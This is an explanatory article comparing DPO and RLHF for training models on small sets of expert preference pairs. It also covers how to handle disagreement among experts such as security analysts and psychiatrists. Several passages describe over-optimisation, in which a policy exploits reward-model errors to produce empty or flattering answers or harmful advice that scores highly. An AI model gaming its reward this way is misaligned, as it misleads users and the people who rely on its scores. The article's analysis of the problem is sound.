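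The textbook *Natural Language Processing* (2026) explains that as the policy changes, it writes text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, and the reward model's scores for such text are unreliable. This can lead to answers that are formally correct but empty, or to flattering ones. *TIGER* tries to limit this by rewriting ideas in a neutral style and adding separate quality checks.

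A security team could raise beta, stop training earlier, or ask analysts to judge the highest-scoring new answers before continuing. In the hospital's case, a few pairs in which an analyst rejects the shutdown would supply the examples missing from the reward model's training data.

### Over-optimisation in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it can also over-optimise. *Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) traces the difference between DPO and RLHF to what each method learns from. DPO learns from people's real choices, but only between a fixed set of answers, while RLHF learns from estimated scores for the answers that the policy currently writes.

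They trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, on HH-RLHF, a public set of 170,000 human comparisons of chat replies. As DPO moved the model further from the reference model, it got better at predicting people's choices between held-out pairs of replies. Its own replies beat the reference model's more often at first, then less often. A team that tracked only accuracy on held-out pairs would have missed the decline. The falling win rates that Pipano and colleagues found after repeated passes of DPO fit the same pattern.

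In the matching RLHF run, which used GRPO, the reward and the quality of the replies rose together throughout. But when He and colleagues varied the penalty over a wider range, models trained against a reward model eventually disagreed with people's held-out choices more often than they agreed. DPO produced better replies than RLHF when both diverged from the reference model by the same small amount, an advantage for an organisation that wants to change its model only slightly.

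Noisy labels may be a bigger problem for DPO than for reinforcement learning from a reward model. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that reward models typically keep their scores within a limited range, whereas the score implied by DPO has no limit. If an expert marks the wrong answer by accident, DPO can therefore keep widening the gap between the two answers' scores in the wrong direction.

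### Which method wins with unlimited data

Shi and colleagues compared the two methods mathematically, first assuming unlimited preference data and perfect training. They measured success in the usual way, as average score minus a KL penalty, using the experts' true scores. The result depends on what each model can represent. A reward model is adequate if some setting of its weights reproduces the true scores, and a policy is adequate if some setting of its weights gives the best possible distribution over answers.

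| | Adequate reward model | Reward model too limited |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate policy | Both methods reach the best policy | DPO reaches the best policy, RLHF may fall short |
| Policy too limited | RLHF reaches the best policy available, DPO may fall short | Either can win |

When the policy is limited, RLHF has the advantage over DPO because it uses the true scores to search for the best compromise among the available policies. DPO instead finds the available policy whose implied scores best predict the experts' choices. If none predicts them perfectly, the one that predicts best may not give the best answers.

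DPO performs better when only the reward model is limited, because that model loses information about the experts' choices that reinforcement learning can't recover later. DPO avoids this loss by learning from the pairs directly. If both models are limited but can represent exactly the same differences between scores, the two methods perform equally well.

Shi and colleagues argue that a policy is generally harder to learn than a reward model. A reward model scores a finished answer, but a policy writes one token at a time and has to account for everything that might follow each token. For example, if the reference model follows an opening word with an answer worth 2 points half the time and one worth 0 the other half, then with a beta of 1 the value of that word is log(0.5 × e² + 0.5 × e⁰), or about 1.43. The policy therefore has to learn a combination of the experts' judgement and how the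 reference model tends to continue an answer.

This helps explain why OpenAI could train InstructGPT's 175-billion-parameter policy with a reward model of only 6 billion parameters. It also suggests that RLHF might suit an organisation that can afford to train only a small policy, provided its reward model is good. With only a few hundred pairs, though, the reward model may be weaker than the policy.

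### When online DPO helps

Online DPO samples new pairs of responses from the current policy during training, has each pair judged, and trains on the judged pairs. The Stanford grading system did something similar after each assignment.

In theory, the benefit of online DPO depends on whether the reward model, the policy or both are too limited. If both are limited in the same way, Shi and colleagues proved that online DPO can sometimes beat both RLHF and standard DPO, because it uses comparisons of answers that the current policy favours. If both are adequate, all three methods have the same optimum, but suitable sampling makes the online loss approximate the real objective more closely during training. That approximation gets worse when differences between scores are large. If only the policy is too limited, online DPO may do no better than standard DPO, even with the specialised sampling.

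These results assume that the new judgements reflect the experts' true preferences, but in practice a reward model often judges the new pairs. He and colleagues argue that online DPO then becomes a form of RLHF and inherits the same errors. In their experiments, the two performed almost identically at each level of divergence. Online DPO is therefore most useful to an organisation whose experts can judge some new pairs after each round of training.

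### Which method needs fewer pairs

No organisation has unlimited pairs. For limited data, Shi and colleagues constructed a task in which an answer has d measurable features but only k of them affect its true score. When k is much smaller than d, the score is sparse. They measured error as the average squared difference between the estimated and true score gaps on n preference pairs:

DPO: error of order d / n

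reward learning that exploits sparsity: error of order k · log d / n

If 10 of 1,000 features matter and there are 2,000 pairs, the first expression gives 0.5 and the second about 0.035, ignoring constants, so reward learning would have about a fourteenth of the error.

The gap arises because DPO has to account for later tokens. Answers in the task have two tokens, and the features of the second depend on many features of the first. The reward model only has to find the 10 features of the first token that matter, while DPO also has to learn how the first token affects the value of the second, which involves many more features.

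In this constructed case, the second token in the pairs always repeats the first, and both methods receive the correct weights for the second token in advance. The proof that DPO can't beat d/n also requires at least on the order of d² pairs, which is a million here. The figures for 2,000 pairs therefore show how the two rates compare but don't predict the errors a team would see.

The better rate for reward learning also assumes that the trainer can search for the best set of 10 features, which is impractical in a large model. A more practical method, which penalises large weights, has a guaranteed error of order √(k · log d / n), or about 0.19. Ignoring constants, this is better than d/n only below about 14,500 pairs, while the proof of DPO's limit requires at least a million. These results therefore don't prove a gap between the practical method and DPO at any number of pairs. Ordinary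 reward-model training doesn't look for a sparse solution, so its general guarantee is d/n, the same as DPO's.

### Whether expert judgement is sparse

Shi and colleagues consider sparse preferences common, and give the example of people choosing a phone mainly on a few factors such as price. They also cite a 2025 study in which 4.2% to 7.5% of a larger model's features were enough to build an effective reward model. At those percentages, 42 to 75 of 1,000 features would matter, instead of 10. The expression for reward learning then gives between 0.15 and 0.26, so reward learning's advantage over DPO shrinks from about 14 times to between 2 and 3.5 times.

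In the payroll decision, the bank's choice to watch the server depends on a combination of facts. Analysts might consider only a few facts, such as when salaries are due, what else the server connects to, how many people are on duty and what the law allows, but the bank might isolate the server if any one of them changed. A model that adds up separate factors would need an extra feature for each combination like this.

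Written rules give a rough idea of how many factors matter in real decisions. The parcel carrier's 62 rules are far fewer than the thousands of features in a language model, but each rule may not correspond to one feature. Expert judgement is probably sparse enough for a reward model to benefit in some tasks, though the formula does not give the size of the benefit.

### What the experiments found

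Shi and colleagues tested their predictions on GPT-2-large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019, with public data on the safety of chat replies. They used an existing model that scores harmlessness as the source of true preferences. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and scoring layer. As predicted, RLHF did better when only the policy was limited, and DPO did better when only the reward model was. RLHF also did worse than DPO when both were limited, probably because the reward model was too weak.

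A separate experiment is more relevant to an organisation with little data. It compared how well a reward model and a DPO model predicted preferences when each was trained on between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs. The reward model did better than the DPO model as the number of pairs fell. It was trained in the ordinary way, with no attempt to find a sparse solution, so this result is better evidence of a practical advantage than the theorem is. But the experiment compared the models only as scorers and did not use the reward model to train a policy.

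In a recent study, He and colleagues compared complete methods using HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, a set of 64,000 AI-labelled preference pairs covering many kinds of instruction. GPT-5.2 then compared each trained model's answers with those of the SFT model it started from. The table shows the share of comparisons each model won, with the second column adjusted for length.

| Method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
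|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.3% | 68.7% |
| Online DPO | 81.7% | 69.3% |
| RLHF with PPO | 80.9% | 72.8% |
| RLHF with RLOO | 84.6% | 70.6% |
| RLHF with GRPO | 81.6% | 73.3% |
| Ultra-DPO | 87.8% | 77.9% |

Neither DPO nor RLHF was consistently better. DPO beat PPO and GRPO on the first dataset and lost to both on the second. The choice of reinforcement-learning algorithm mattered about as much as the choice between RLHF and DPO.

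Ultra-DPO, the method He and colleagues propose, did best on both. It applies DPO to the human pairs and also samples new answers, which it rates with DPO's implied score instead of a reward model. With half of the HH-RLHF labels, it beat every other method trained on all of them. Half of that dataset is still about 85,000 comparisons, and the smallest share they tested was about 17,000, so the result is weak evidence about training on 500 pairs.

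Older comparisons disagreed in much the same way. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO could beat PPO, which Shi and colleagues now attribute partly to a weak reward model. Two 2024 studies found that PPO could do better. In one, Xu and colleagues found that PPO with the right settings could consistently beat DPO on benchmarks, according to Shi and colleagues. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) concludes from those studies that RLHF can win with carefully tuned PPO, while DPO is more stable and needs less tuning. The other 2024 study, by Ivison and colleagues, found that better preference data improved results by 8%, compared with 2.5% for switching from DPO to PPO, according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026). For an organisation with a fixed budget, that is a good argument for spending more on experts' comparisons before paying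 for reinforcement learning.

The experiments in this comparison all used general chat, safety and instruction data labelled by ordinary annotators or AI models, not one organisation's expert decisions. The physicians' triage study used an expert's decisions, but it compared DPO with SFT and did not test RLHF.

### A reward model trained on scientists' preferences

The first half of RLHF, fitting a reward model, has had a large test on expert judgement. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to judge hypotheses that AI models had generated from the puzzles in their papers. Each scientist rated five hypotheses from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. Removing careless responses left 25,139 sets of ratings from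 5,259 scientists.

Qwen3-14B was trained as a reward model on preference pairs made from the ratings. Each pair compared two hypotheses judged by the same person. The loss was based on the Bradley–Terry model, adjusted for the size of the gap between the two ratings.

Five ranked hypotheses can produce ten pairs, but Bao and colleagues used only the four pairs of neighbours in the ranking. The other six follow logically from those four. Including them caused severe overfitting, and accuracy was about 90% on the training pairs but under 60% on new ones. A security team that asks analysts to rank five responses to an incident should expect the same problem if it trains on all ten pairs, and shouldn't count them as ten independent judgements.

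On 5,000 held-out pairs, a model trained only on biology predicted the scientists' preferences 69% of the time for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. The best public general-purpose reward model scored between 49% and 55%, close to chance. Bao and colleagues report gains of up to 27% over the strongest such baselines, and 14 percentage points on average.

Those baselines scored each hypothesis separately. AI judges did much better when they saw both hypotheses and chose one. The table compares the most accurate of three such judges with a single reward model trained on all four fields.

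| Quality judged | Reward model, range across fields | Best AI judge comparing pairs directly |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 62–63% | 61% |
| Feasibility | 57–66% | 59% |
| Probability of being true | 64–68% | 61% |

Thousands of scientists' ratings gave a small gain over this stronger competitor for novelty and an inconsistent one for feasibility. But the judges' choices shifted when the researchers reworded the same question. All three date from 2025, so a current model might do better. An organisation should therefore test a good general-purpose model on direct comparisons before training its own scorer.

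The paper also says that its reward models exceed the 61% agreement between human reviewers. The researchers calculated that figure from 26,731 conference submissions by checking how often two sets of reviewers preferred the same paper in a pair. Those reviewers judged whole papers instead of short hypotheses, and within each set, different people could review the two papers. The reward model had the easier task of predicting choices within one person's ratings. The comparison gives a sense of how much experts disagree, but it doesn't show that the model judges hypotheses better than a second scientist would.

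Models trained on novelty alone predicted feasibility no better than chance, so a scorer for one kind of decision may be useless for another. Specialised models beat the general one in biology and social science, where data were plentiful, but not always in chemistry and medicine. A bank with few pairs about how to contain intruders might therefore benefit from adding its pairs on related decisions, as long as the case description identifies which decision each pair concerns.

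### Reusing and inspecting the scorer

A reward model remains useful after training. It can rank several answers to a new incident so the analyst sees the best one first, and it can flag a recommendation that scores far below the alternatives. Lambert covers two simple uses that need no reinforcement learning. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes several answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. In rejection sampling, the trainer collects the highest-scoring answers and runs SFT on them. Both methods can still select answers that score well only because of errors in the score, especially when the system picks from very many answers.

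*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trains a model to judge which of two papers is better, then uses the same model to guide another that proposes research ideas. The judge's training signal came from citations, so it learned how the research community responds to papers rather than what selected experts would choose.

A model trained with DPO can also score answers, using the probability it assigns to each one. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) used this method for legal questions in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*. They had 940 training pairs, close to what an organisation might collect, though AI judges supplied the labels. Differences in length between the two answers in a pair distorted what the models learned. After the researchers balanced the lengths and added general pairs, their best model chose the preferred legal answer up to 25.6 percentage points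 more often than before training. They also had to average the log-probabilities over each answer's tokens, because summing them favours short answers.

DPO's implied score may generalise less well to unfamiliar wording than an explicit reward model's score does. He et al. cite evidence that it can rely more on superficial features. An organisation that mainly wants a scorer should probably train a reward model.

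Most reward models give a number without a reason. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) describes a more transparent design. It assesses each research proposal on separate criteria and records the evidence for each. It then learns a general way of combining the assessments and uses a small number of choices to adapt it to one researcher. A hospital could score each response to an incident for risk to patient records, effect on salaries and loss of evidence, then learn from its analysts' choices how much each criterion should count. A manager could see why one response scored higher and question any part of the score.

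### Choosing a method for a few hundred to a few thousand pairs

The table compares DPO, full RLHF, and a reward model used only to select answers. The computing times come from small experiments by Shi and colleagues, and larger models would take longer.

| | DPO | Reward model as selector | Full RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | About 1,000 clear decisions can be enough for a narrow task. Learns only from labelled pairs. | Needs similar pairs, and can then rank answers to unlabelled cases. | Uses the same pairs plus many unlabelled cases. Experts must check new answers for exploited errors. |
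| Compute | Up to 40 minutes on one graphics card. | Similar training time, but the model must write several answers to each case in use. | Two to three hours on four cards. |
| Staff skill | Ordinary fine-tuning experience, with few settings to tune. | Ordinary fine-tuning experience, plus testing of the scores. | Experience with reinforcement learning and time for careful tuning. |
| Reuse of the scorer | Possible, but less dependable on unfamiliar wording. | Yes. | Yes. |
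| Inspection | Only by testing the model's answers. | Staff can see every score, and the reasons too if the model scores separate criteria. | Staff can see the scores, but must test the policy separately. |
| Updating | Add pairs and retrain the policy. | Add pairs and retrain only the scorer. | Retrain the scorer, then the policy. |

For most organisations with this much data, SFT followed by DPO is the sensible first choice. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that RLHF can do better when skilled staff tune it well, but the newer comparison by He and colleagues found no consistent advantage. In Ivison and colleagues' study, better data produced a larger gain than changing the training method.

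A reward model is a reasonable next step if the policy already writes good answers but doesn't reliably put the best one first. It is also a low-effort way to find out whether RLHF could work. If the reward model can't predict experts' choices on new cases better than a general-purpose judge, training a policy against it will probably make the policy worse.

Full RLHF makes most sense when the policy keeps writing answers that the experts' pairs don't cover, the organisation has thousands of unlabelled cases, and the scorer has passed that test. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* similarly recommends PPO when preference data cover too few of the possible answers, and suggests budgeting for four to eight times the training cost. The team should also set aside experts' time during training to check for bad advice that scores highly, such as shutting down the hospital's network.

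## What to do when experts disagree

DPO and RLHF both assume that an answer has one true score for the whole organisation and that experts depart from it only by chance. But experts also disagree because they know different things, read the instructions differently or hold different views about what matters. Careless clicks and considered differences of opinion need different responses, so an organisation has to find out why its experts disagree before it combines their judgements.

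### Four causes of the same split

Suppose five analysts compare the two responses to the payroll login, and three prefer isolating the server while two prefer watching it. This split could have at least four causes.

An expert's label may be a mistake. An analyst might click the wrong option, or overlook the rule that a second employee must approve every change of bank details. Asking the analyst to look again will usually reveal the mistake, and the organisation should then correct the label. Adding raters also helps, because unrelated mistakes tend to cancel out.

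The analysts may have different information. Perhaps the three who chose isolation know that the bank already has tonight's salary file, so disconnecting the server won't delay anyone's pay, while the other two assume that the payroll run still needs the server. The organisation can fix this by adding the fact to the case description and asking all five again.

Experts may disagree because the criteria are ambiguous. For example, a guideline might tell analysts to isolate a server when there is "a risk of spread". Two analysts might take this to mean signs that the intruder is moving to other machines, while three take it to mean any connection the intruder could use. Someone has to define the phrase, give one example that meets the definition and one that doesn't, and have the experts judge the affected cases again. The experts can still weigh the risk of spread against other factors.

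Finally, the analysts may hold different professional standards. All five have the same facts and read the guideline the same way, but three believe a responder's first duty is to stop further damage, and two believe it is to find out how far the intruder has got. More facts or more raters won't resolve this disagreement. Somebody with authority has to decide which standard the organisation will follow, or when each one applies.

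An easy way to tell these causes apart is to show each analyst the others' reasons and ask for the decision again. Disagreements caused by slips or missing facts tend to disappear. An argument about what a word means suggests that the guideline is unclear, and any other disagreement that remains is probably about standards.

Outright mistakes may cause only a minority of disagreements. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two public sets of comparisons between chatbot answers. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. Errors in the answers played a part in only 14% and 24% of those disagreements, respectively. Unclear requests played a part in about a fifth, and different tastes in length in around 40%. Taste in length should matter less to a security team that has matched its two options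 for length, but the study still gives good reason not to assume that outvoted experts are wrong.

Clear criteria still leave room for judgement. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) compares annotators to judges, who have discretion when principles conflict or don't settle a case. For instance, a chatbot answering a worried patient should be accurate, refer the patient to a doctor and avoid causing alarm. Annotators who rank these aims differently will prefer different answers. But judges usually give reasons that other courts can review, whereas a preference label records only which answer the annotator preferred.

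### Why organisations score the same software flaw differently

Software vulnerability ratings provide a large test of how these causes combine in security work. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) rates flaws with a standard scoring system, and so do hundreds of companies, research groups and other bodies that register them. The system has eight basic measures, such as how complex an attack would be and whether a user has to do something for it to succeed.

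Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026) compared 44,180 flaws that both the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) and another body had scored, in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*. For 194 of the 266 other bodies (73%), the typical flaw received a different value from the NVD's on at least one of the eight measures. They then discussed examples with the NVD, six of the other bodies and seven further experts, and identified eight causes of disagreement.

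All four situations from the payroll example appear among them. Some bodies submitted incorrect data. Others knew technical details that the NVD did not, or published descriptions too short to justify a score. The scoring standard was ambiguous, which is partly why its latest version splits attack complexity into two measures. Organisations also modelled risk differently. When a flaw allowed both an easy attack and a difficult one, one body scored the attack with the greater impact, while others might combine the two.

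In some cases both scores were right. A Linux distributor that turns on an extra security feature by default can reasonably rate a flaw as less severe than the software's original developers do, because the flaw is harder to exploit on the distributor's systems. This is a clear example of organisation-specific judgement, and changing one score to match the other would make it wrong.

Missing detail or unequal information contributed to the disagreement in nine of the 12 examples that the researchers describe in detail. They chose these as illustrations, so the proportion may not hold more widely. From 2025, longer descriptions became more common and disagreement fell. The share of bodies that typically differed from the NVD dropped from 48% to 16%. Better descriptions may explain some of that drop, but the measure counts a flaw as agreed if the NVD has published no score of its own, so it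 would also fall if the NVD scored fewer flaws.

The disagreements matter for training because, as Zhang, Massacci and Zhang warn, models that predict scores from descriptions may learn one source's appetite for risk rather than severity. When they rebuilt an existing model of this kind and tested it on flaws scored by Wordfence, a WordPress security company, its accuracy on user interaction was about 40% lower than the original published figure.

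### How to measure agreement

In this invented example, two analysts score ten incidents for seriousness from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 means isolating the server.

| Incident | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst A | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Analyst B | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

Percentage agreement is the share of cases on which the experts make the same decision. They differ on only two of the ten incidents (8 and 9), so their agreement is 80%.

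That figure flatters them, because each analyst isolates in eight cases out of ten. Two people who did so at random would agree 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

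The intraclass correlation (ICC) uses the scores themselves. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the cases:

ICC = variation between cases / (variation between cases + variation between raters + remaining variation)

Here it is about 0.65, which is higher than kappa because it counts near misses as partial agreement and the analysts never differ by more than a point.

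A single statistic doesn't show why experts disagree. If analyst B had scored every incident one point below analyst A, the ICC would be 0.66, almost the same. But the two analysts would rank all ten incidents identically and choose the same winner in any preference pair. The organisation should therefore look at each expert's average and the direction of the differences as well as the overall statistic.

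Agreement also depends on which cases the experts see. Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, had four security analysts at an Indonesian telecoms operator review several sets of alerts. On an ordinary queue, kappa was −0.021, about what chance would produce, and the share of escalated alerts that were real threats ranged from 14% to 80% between reviews. On alerts picked out by an anomaly detector, that share was 100% in both reviews, probably because nearly everything in the set was a threat. An average over easy and hard cases would hide disagreement on the hard ones, so a team should calculate agreement separately for each kind of decision. The level of agreement also limits how closely the team can expect any model to match its experts.

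### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested whether similar training and a shared rubric are enough to make experts agree. They wrote 90 messages from imaginary people with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Four AI models each answered every message, producing 360 responses.

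Three certified psychiatrists scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including likelihood of harm, correctness, empathy and clarity about the limits of an AI's role. They used a rubric that described what each score meant, and first spent 90 minutes going through it, scoring practice examples and discussing their differences. They then scored the responses alone, without knowing which model had written each one.

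The three psychiatrists' agreement was poor on all eight qualities. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) ranged from 0.087 for clarity about the AI's role to 0.295 for active listening, and anything below 0.40 is poor under a common guideline. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores was more reliable, with ICCs between 0.223 and 0.556, but none reached 0.60, the guideline's threshold for good reliability.

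Jafari and colleagues report that three psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. The psychiatrists' scores lay an average of 0.598 points from their mean for responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. However, their table shows a slightly higher average, 0.602, for responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations. The gap between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant but small, at 0.137 points on a five-point scale.

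When psychiatrists A and C disagreed, A usually gave the higher score. A scored higher than C in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%. On clarity about the AI's role, C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. Of the 170 responses that A gave a 4, C gave 163 a 2.

Interviews of 45 to 60 minutes each helped explain why the psychiatrists disagreed. Psychiatrist A looked first for anything that could hurt the user and was fairly satisfied if a response avoided it. B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and thought a safe but cold reply could put them off. C stressed the user's culture and circumstances, which the model could not know. C also gave high marks for clarity only when the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, whereas A thought it enough for the response to suggest professional help without claiming to be therapy. Jafari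 and colleagues conclude that these were coherent clinical approaches and that further discussion would not have removed the differences.

Part of the disagreement may come from the rubric's wording. A 2 for clarity meant "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", while a 4 required a clear statement of the AI's role and a recommendation to seek care where needed. A response that recommends a therapist but never mentions being an AI fits neither description, so C could reasonably give it a 2 and A a 4. Separate questions about the disclaimer and the advice would have shown how much disagreement remained.

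The paper's interpretation of C's harm scores also conflicts with the rubric. C gave the highest scores of the three, averaging above 4.7, and Jafari and colleagues take this to mean that C saw the most danger, in keeping with C's strict approach. But in the rubric a 5 means no foreseeable harm. If C followed the rubric, C thought the responses were safer than the other two did, which weakens the account of C as consistently strict.

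The low ICCs also need cautious interpretation. Most responses scored near the top for safety, so there was little real variation between them to measure. The psychiatrists also scored responses instead of choosing between two. Choosing between pairs would have cancelled out any constant difference in strictness, so the study doesn't show how often they would have picked different winners.

With only one psychiatrist for each approach, we can't separate the effect of the approach from that of the person. All three psychiatrists trained in the United States. Each rated every response only once, so some of the variation may come from inconsistency in a rater's own judgments. Jafari and colleagues fairly call their result an existence proof. It is strong evidence against assuming that qualified people with a good rubric will agree, but it offers little evidence about how often incident responders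 disagree or whether their reasons would be as hard to reconcile.

### What training does with a 60/40 split

Suppose that over many similar cases, 60% of the experts' choices favour isolating the server (A) and 40% favour watching it (B). If every choice goes into the training data, the average loss for a margin m is:

loss = −0.6 · log sigmoid(m) − 0.4 · log sigmoid(−m)

The slope of this curve is sigmoid(m) − 0.6, so the loss is lowest when sigmoid(m) = 0.6. That gives:

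m = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 = 0.405

Up to this point the method has recorded the split accurately. But the DPO margin is β times the change in the log-odds of A over B, so to reach a margin of 0.405, training has to change the log-odds by 0.405/β, which multiplies the odds by 1.5^(1/β).

At a beta of 0.1, this is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. A model that began indifferent ends up choosing isolation about 98% of the time, and one that began by recommending isolation in only 20% of cases ends up at about 94%. RLHF has the same ideal solution, because the reward model learns a gap of 0.405 and the formula for the best policy divides that gap by beta.

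As in the earlier 75% example, with a beta of 1, a model that initially gave both answers equally often would end up matching the experts' proportions. But the same beta applies to every case, so the model would also give the minority's answer 5% of the time where 95% of the experts agree.

Majority voting removes even the record of the split. If the same five analysts divide three to two on every case of this kind, each case gets a single label in favour of isolation. Training can then keep pushing the model towards certainty, as if everyone had agreed, and nobody who inspects the labels later can tell a 3–2 vote from a 5–0 vote.

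Keeping every vote is better, but a reward model may still fail to learn where the splits are. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained standard reward models on all the annotators' choices and found that the gap between the two answers' scores was about as large when people disagreed as when they agreed. Using small gaps to identify the disputed pairs worked slightly worse than random guessing. Ideally, a model would learn the splits from the votes, but that assumes plenty of data on each kind of case, and these models had only a few votes on each pair.

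Preference pairs also can't distinguish a team in which everyone slightly favours isolation from one in which 60% are certain it's right and 40% are certain it's wrong. Both teams produce the same split of choices. A manager would want to handle the two teams very differently, which is a good reason to record who made each choice and how strongly they felt.

### Remedies and what they cost

| Remedy | Where it helps | Main cost |
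|---|---|---|
| Discussion before labelling | Missing facts and unclear criteria | Experts' time, and pressure to agree with senior colleagues |
| Soft labels, which record the share of votes | Close calls in the training data | Several judgements on each case |
| A reward model that predicts spread | Finding contested answers | Several judgements, extra quality labels and more complex training |
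| Adding role or context to the case | Standards that vary with known circumstances | Fewer pairs for each group, and someone must choose the role in use |
| A named decision-maker | Differences in standards that need one answer | One person's time and blind spots |
| Sending contested cases to a person | Serious decisions that can wait briefly | Staff on call, and delay |

Discussion is a natural first step because it can also improve the case descriptions and the guideline. If the experts recorded their choices independently beforehand, the organisation can see who changed their mind and why. The psychiatrists still disagreed widely after 90 minutes of preparation, so a team shouldn't expect one meeting to settle differences in standards.

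A soft label records the proportion of votes an answer received, such as 0.6, instead of just which answer won. Training on soft labels is equivalent to training on each vote separately, so at a low beta the policy will still recommend isolation nearly every time. Soft labels mainly help a scorer, which can learn to be less confident.

Results for soft labels are mixed. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) trained small reward models on public data with split votes. When the models were trained on MultiPref, majority labels gave higher accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark (75.9% against 71.7%). Soft labels gave higher accuracy on a second benchmark, PPE-P (59.3% against 57.1%), and predicted probabilities there that were closer to people's actual choices. When the models were trained on HelpSteer3, soft labels gave higher accuracy on both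 benchmarks, by 1.7 and 0.6 percentage points.

A proportion ignores how strong each expert's preference is. Three mild preferences for isolation might deserve less weight than two strong ones for watching. Numerical ratings of strength are hard to compare if experts use the scale differently, as the psychiatrists did. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, instead compare two preferences to see which is stronger, and train the model to separate the answers further in the stronger one. One version was about eight percentage points more accurate on held-out pairs than the nearest alternative. They took the comparisons of strength from AI-generated scores, so the result doesn't show that experts would find such comparisons easy to make.

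A reward model can also represent disagreement directly by giving each answer an average score, r, and a spread, s. Under one common version, with Φ standing for the cumulative normal distribution:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²) )

A wide spread brings this probability closer to 50%. But doubling every average and every spread leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so preference pairs alone can't determine the true values. Fang and colleagues proved that two coarse labels on individual answers solve this problem, one for whether the answer clears a low standard and one for whether it clears a high one. A security team could collect these labels by asking whether a response is acceptable and whether it is good enough to use unchanged.

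One such model, trained on MultiPref with extra labels from an AI judge, scored 80.4% on RewardBench, compared with 73.2% for a model that predicted spread without those labels. On PPE-P it scored 58.2%, slightly below the ordinary model with soft labels. Some of the gain may come from the AI judge's knowledge. But when the researchers used the reward models to train a policy with PPO, the model with the extra labels stayed stable, while those trained on majority votes or without the extra labels soon began to reward bad answers.

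Predicting which cases people will dispute is much harder. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested models that predict spread by showing them one disputed pair and one undisputed pair. The best model picked the disputed pair about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing, which is too weak for such a model to be the only safeguard. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a more flexible model that gives a probability to every possible rating, so it can represent one group that rates an answer highly and another that rates it badly. It improved accuracy on general benchmarks by 2.9% to 7.4%, but those benchmarks test whether a model picks the better answer, not whether it has identified the two groups.

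Adding the expert's role to the case lets a model learn different preferences for, say, investigators and system administrators. The vulnerability study offers indirect evidence that preferences vary by role, because disagreements with the NVD varied by type of organisation. When their scores differed from the NVD's, software vendors tended to score flaws about 1.2 points higher out of ten, and researchers about 1.1 points lower. But dividing 500 pairs among four roles leaves only 125 for each. Someone also has to tell the model which role to adopt during an incident, and that choice may determine the answer.

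Recording the context of a decision is often more useful than recording the expert's role. If night-shift analysts isolate more often because they work alone, the case should state how many people are on duty. The model could then learn one rule for both shifts, which would still apply if the night shift grew.

A named decision-maker produces the most consistent labels. The physicians' triage models learned from one doctor's decisions and improved with 1,300 of them. But the model also learns that person's mistakes. The decision-maker should therefore see the other experts' reasons, write down their own for contested cases and let someone else review a sample.

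Some disagreements don't need to be resolved, because both options are acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia whether each of three AI answers to a question was acceptable, rather than which was best. Three people judged each of 107 questions. For 79% of the questions, a majority accepted at least two answers, so choosing a single winner would have discarded at least one acceptable answer. Chance could produce a similar figure, because people accepted 65% of all the answers, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of the questions would have had at least two answers with majority support. Asking experts whether each response is acceptable is still useful, because two analysts who accept both have less to settle than two who each think the other's choice is dangerous.

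Sending contested cases to a person works only if the system can recognise them. An AI judge's confidence is a poor guide to whether people disagree. In tests by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, a judge named a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs that people disagreed on and 73.1% of those they agreed on. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) describes an alert-triage system that compares two predictive models and alerts an operator when they differ. Both models can make the same mistake, and comparing them won't reveal it, so the system adds a separate estimate of risk.

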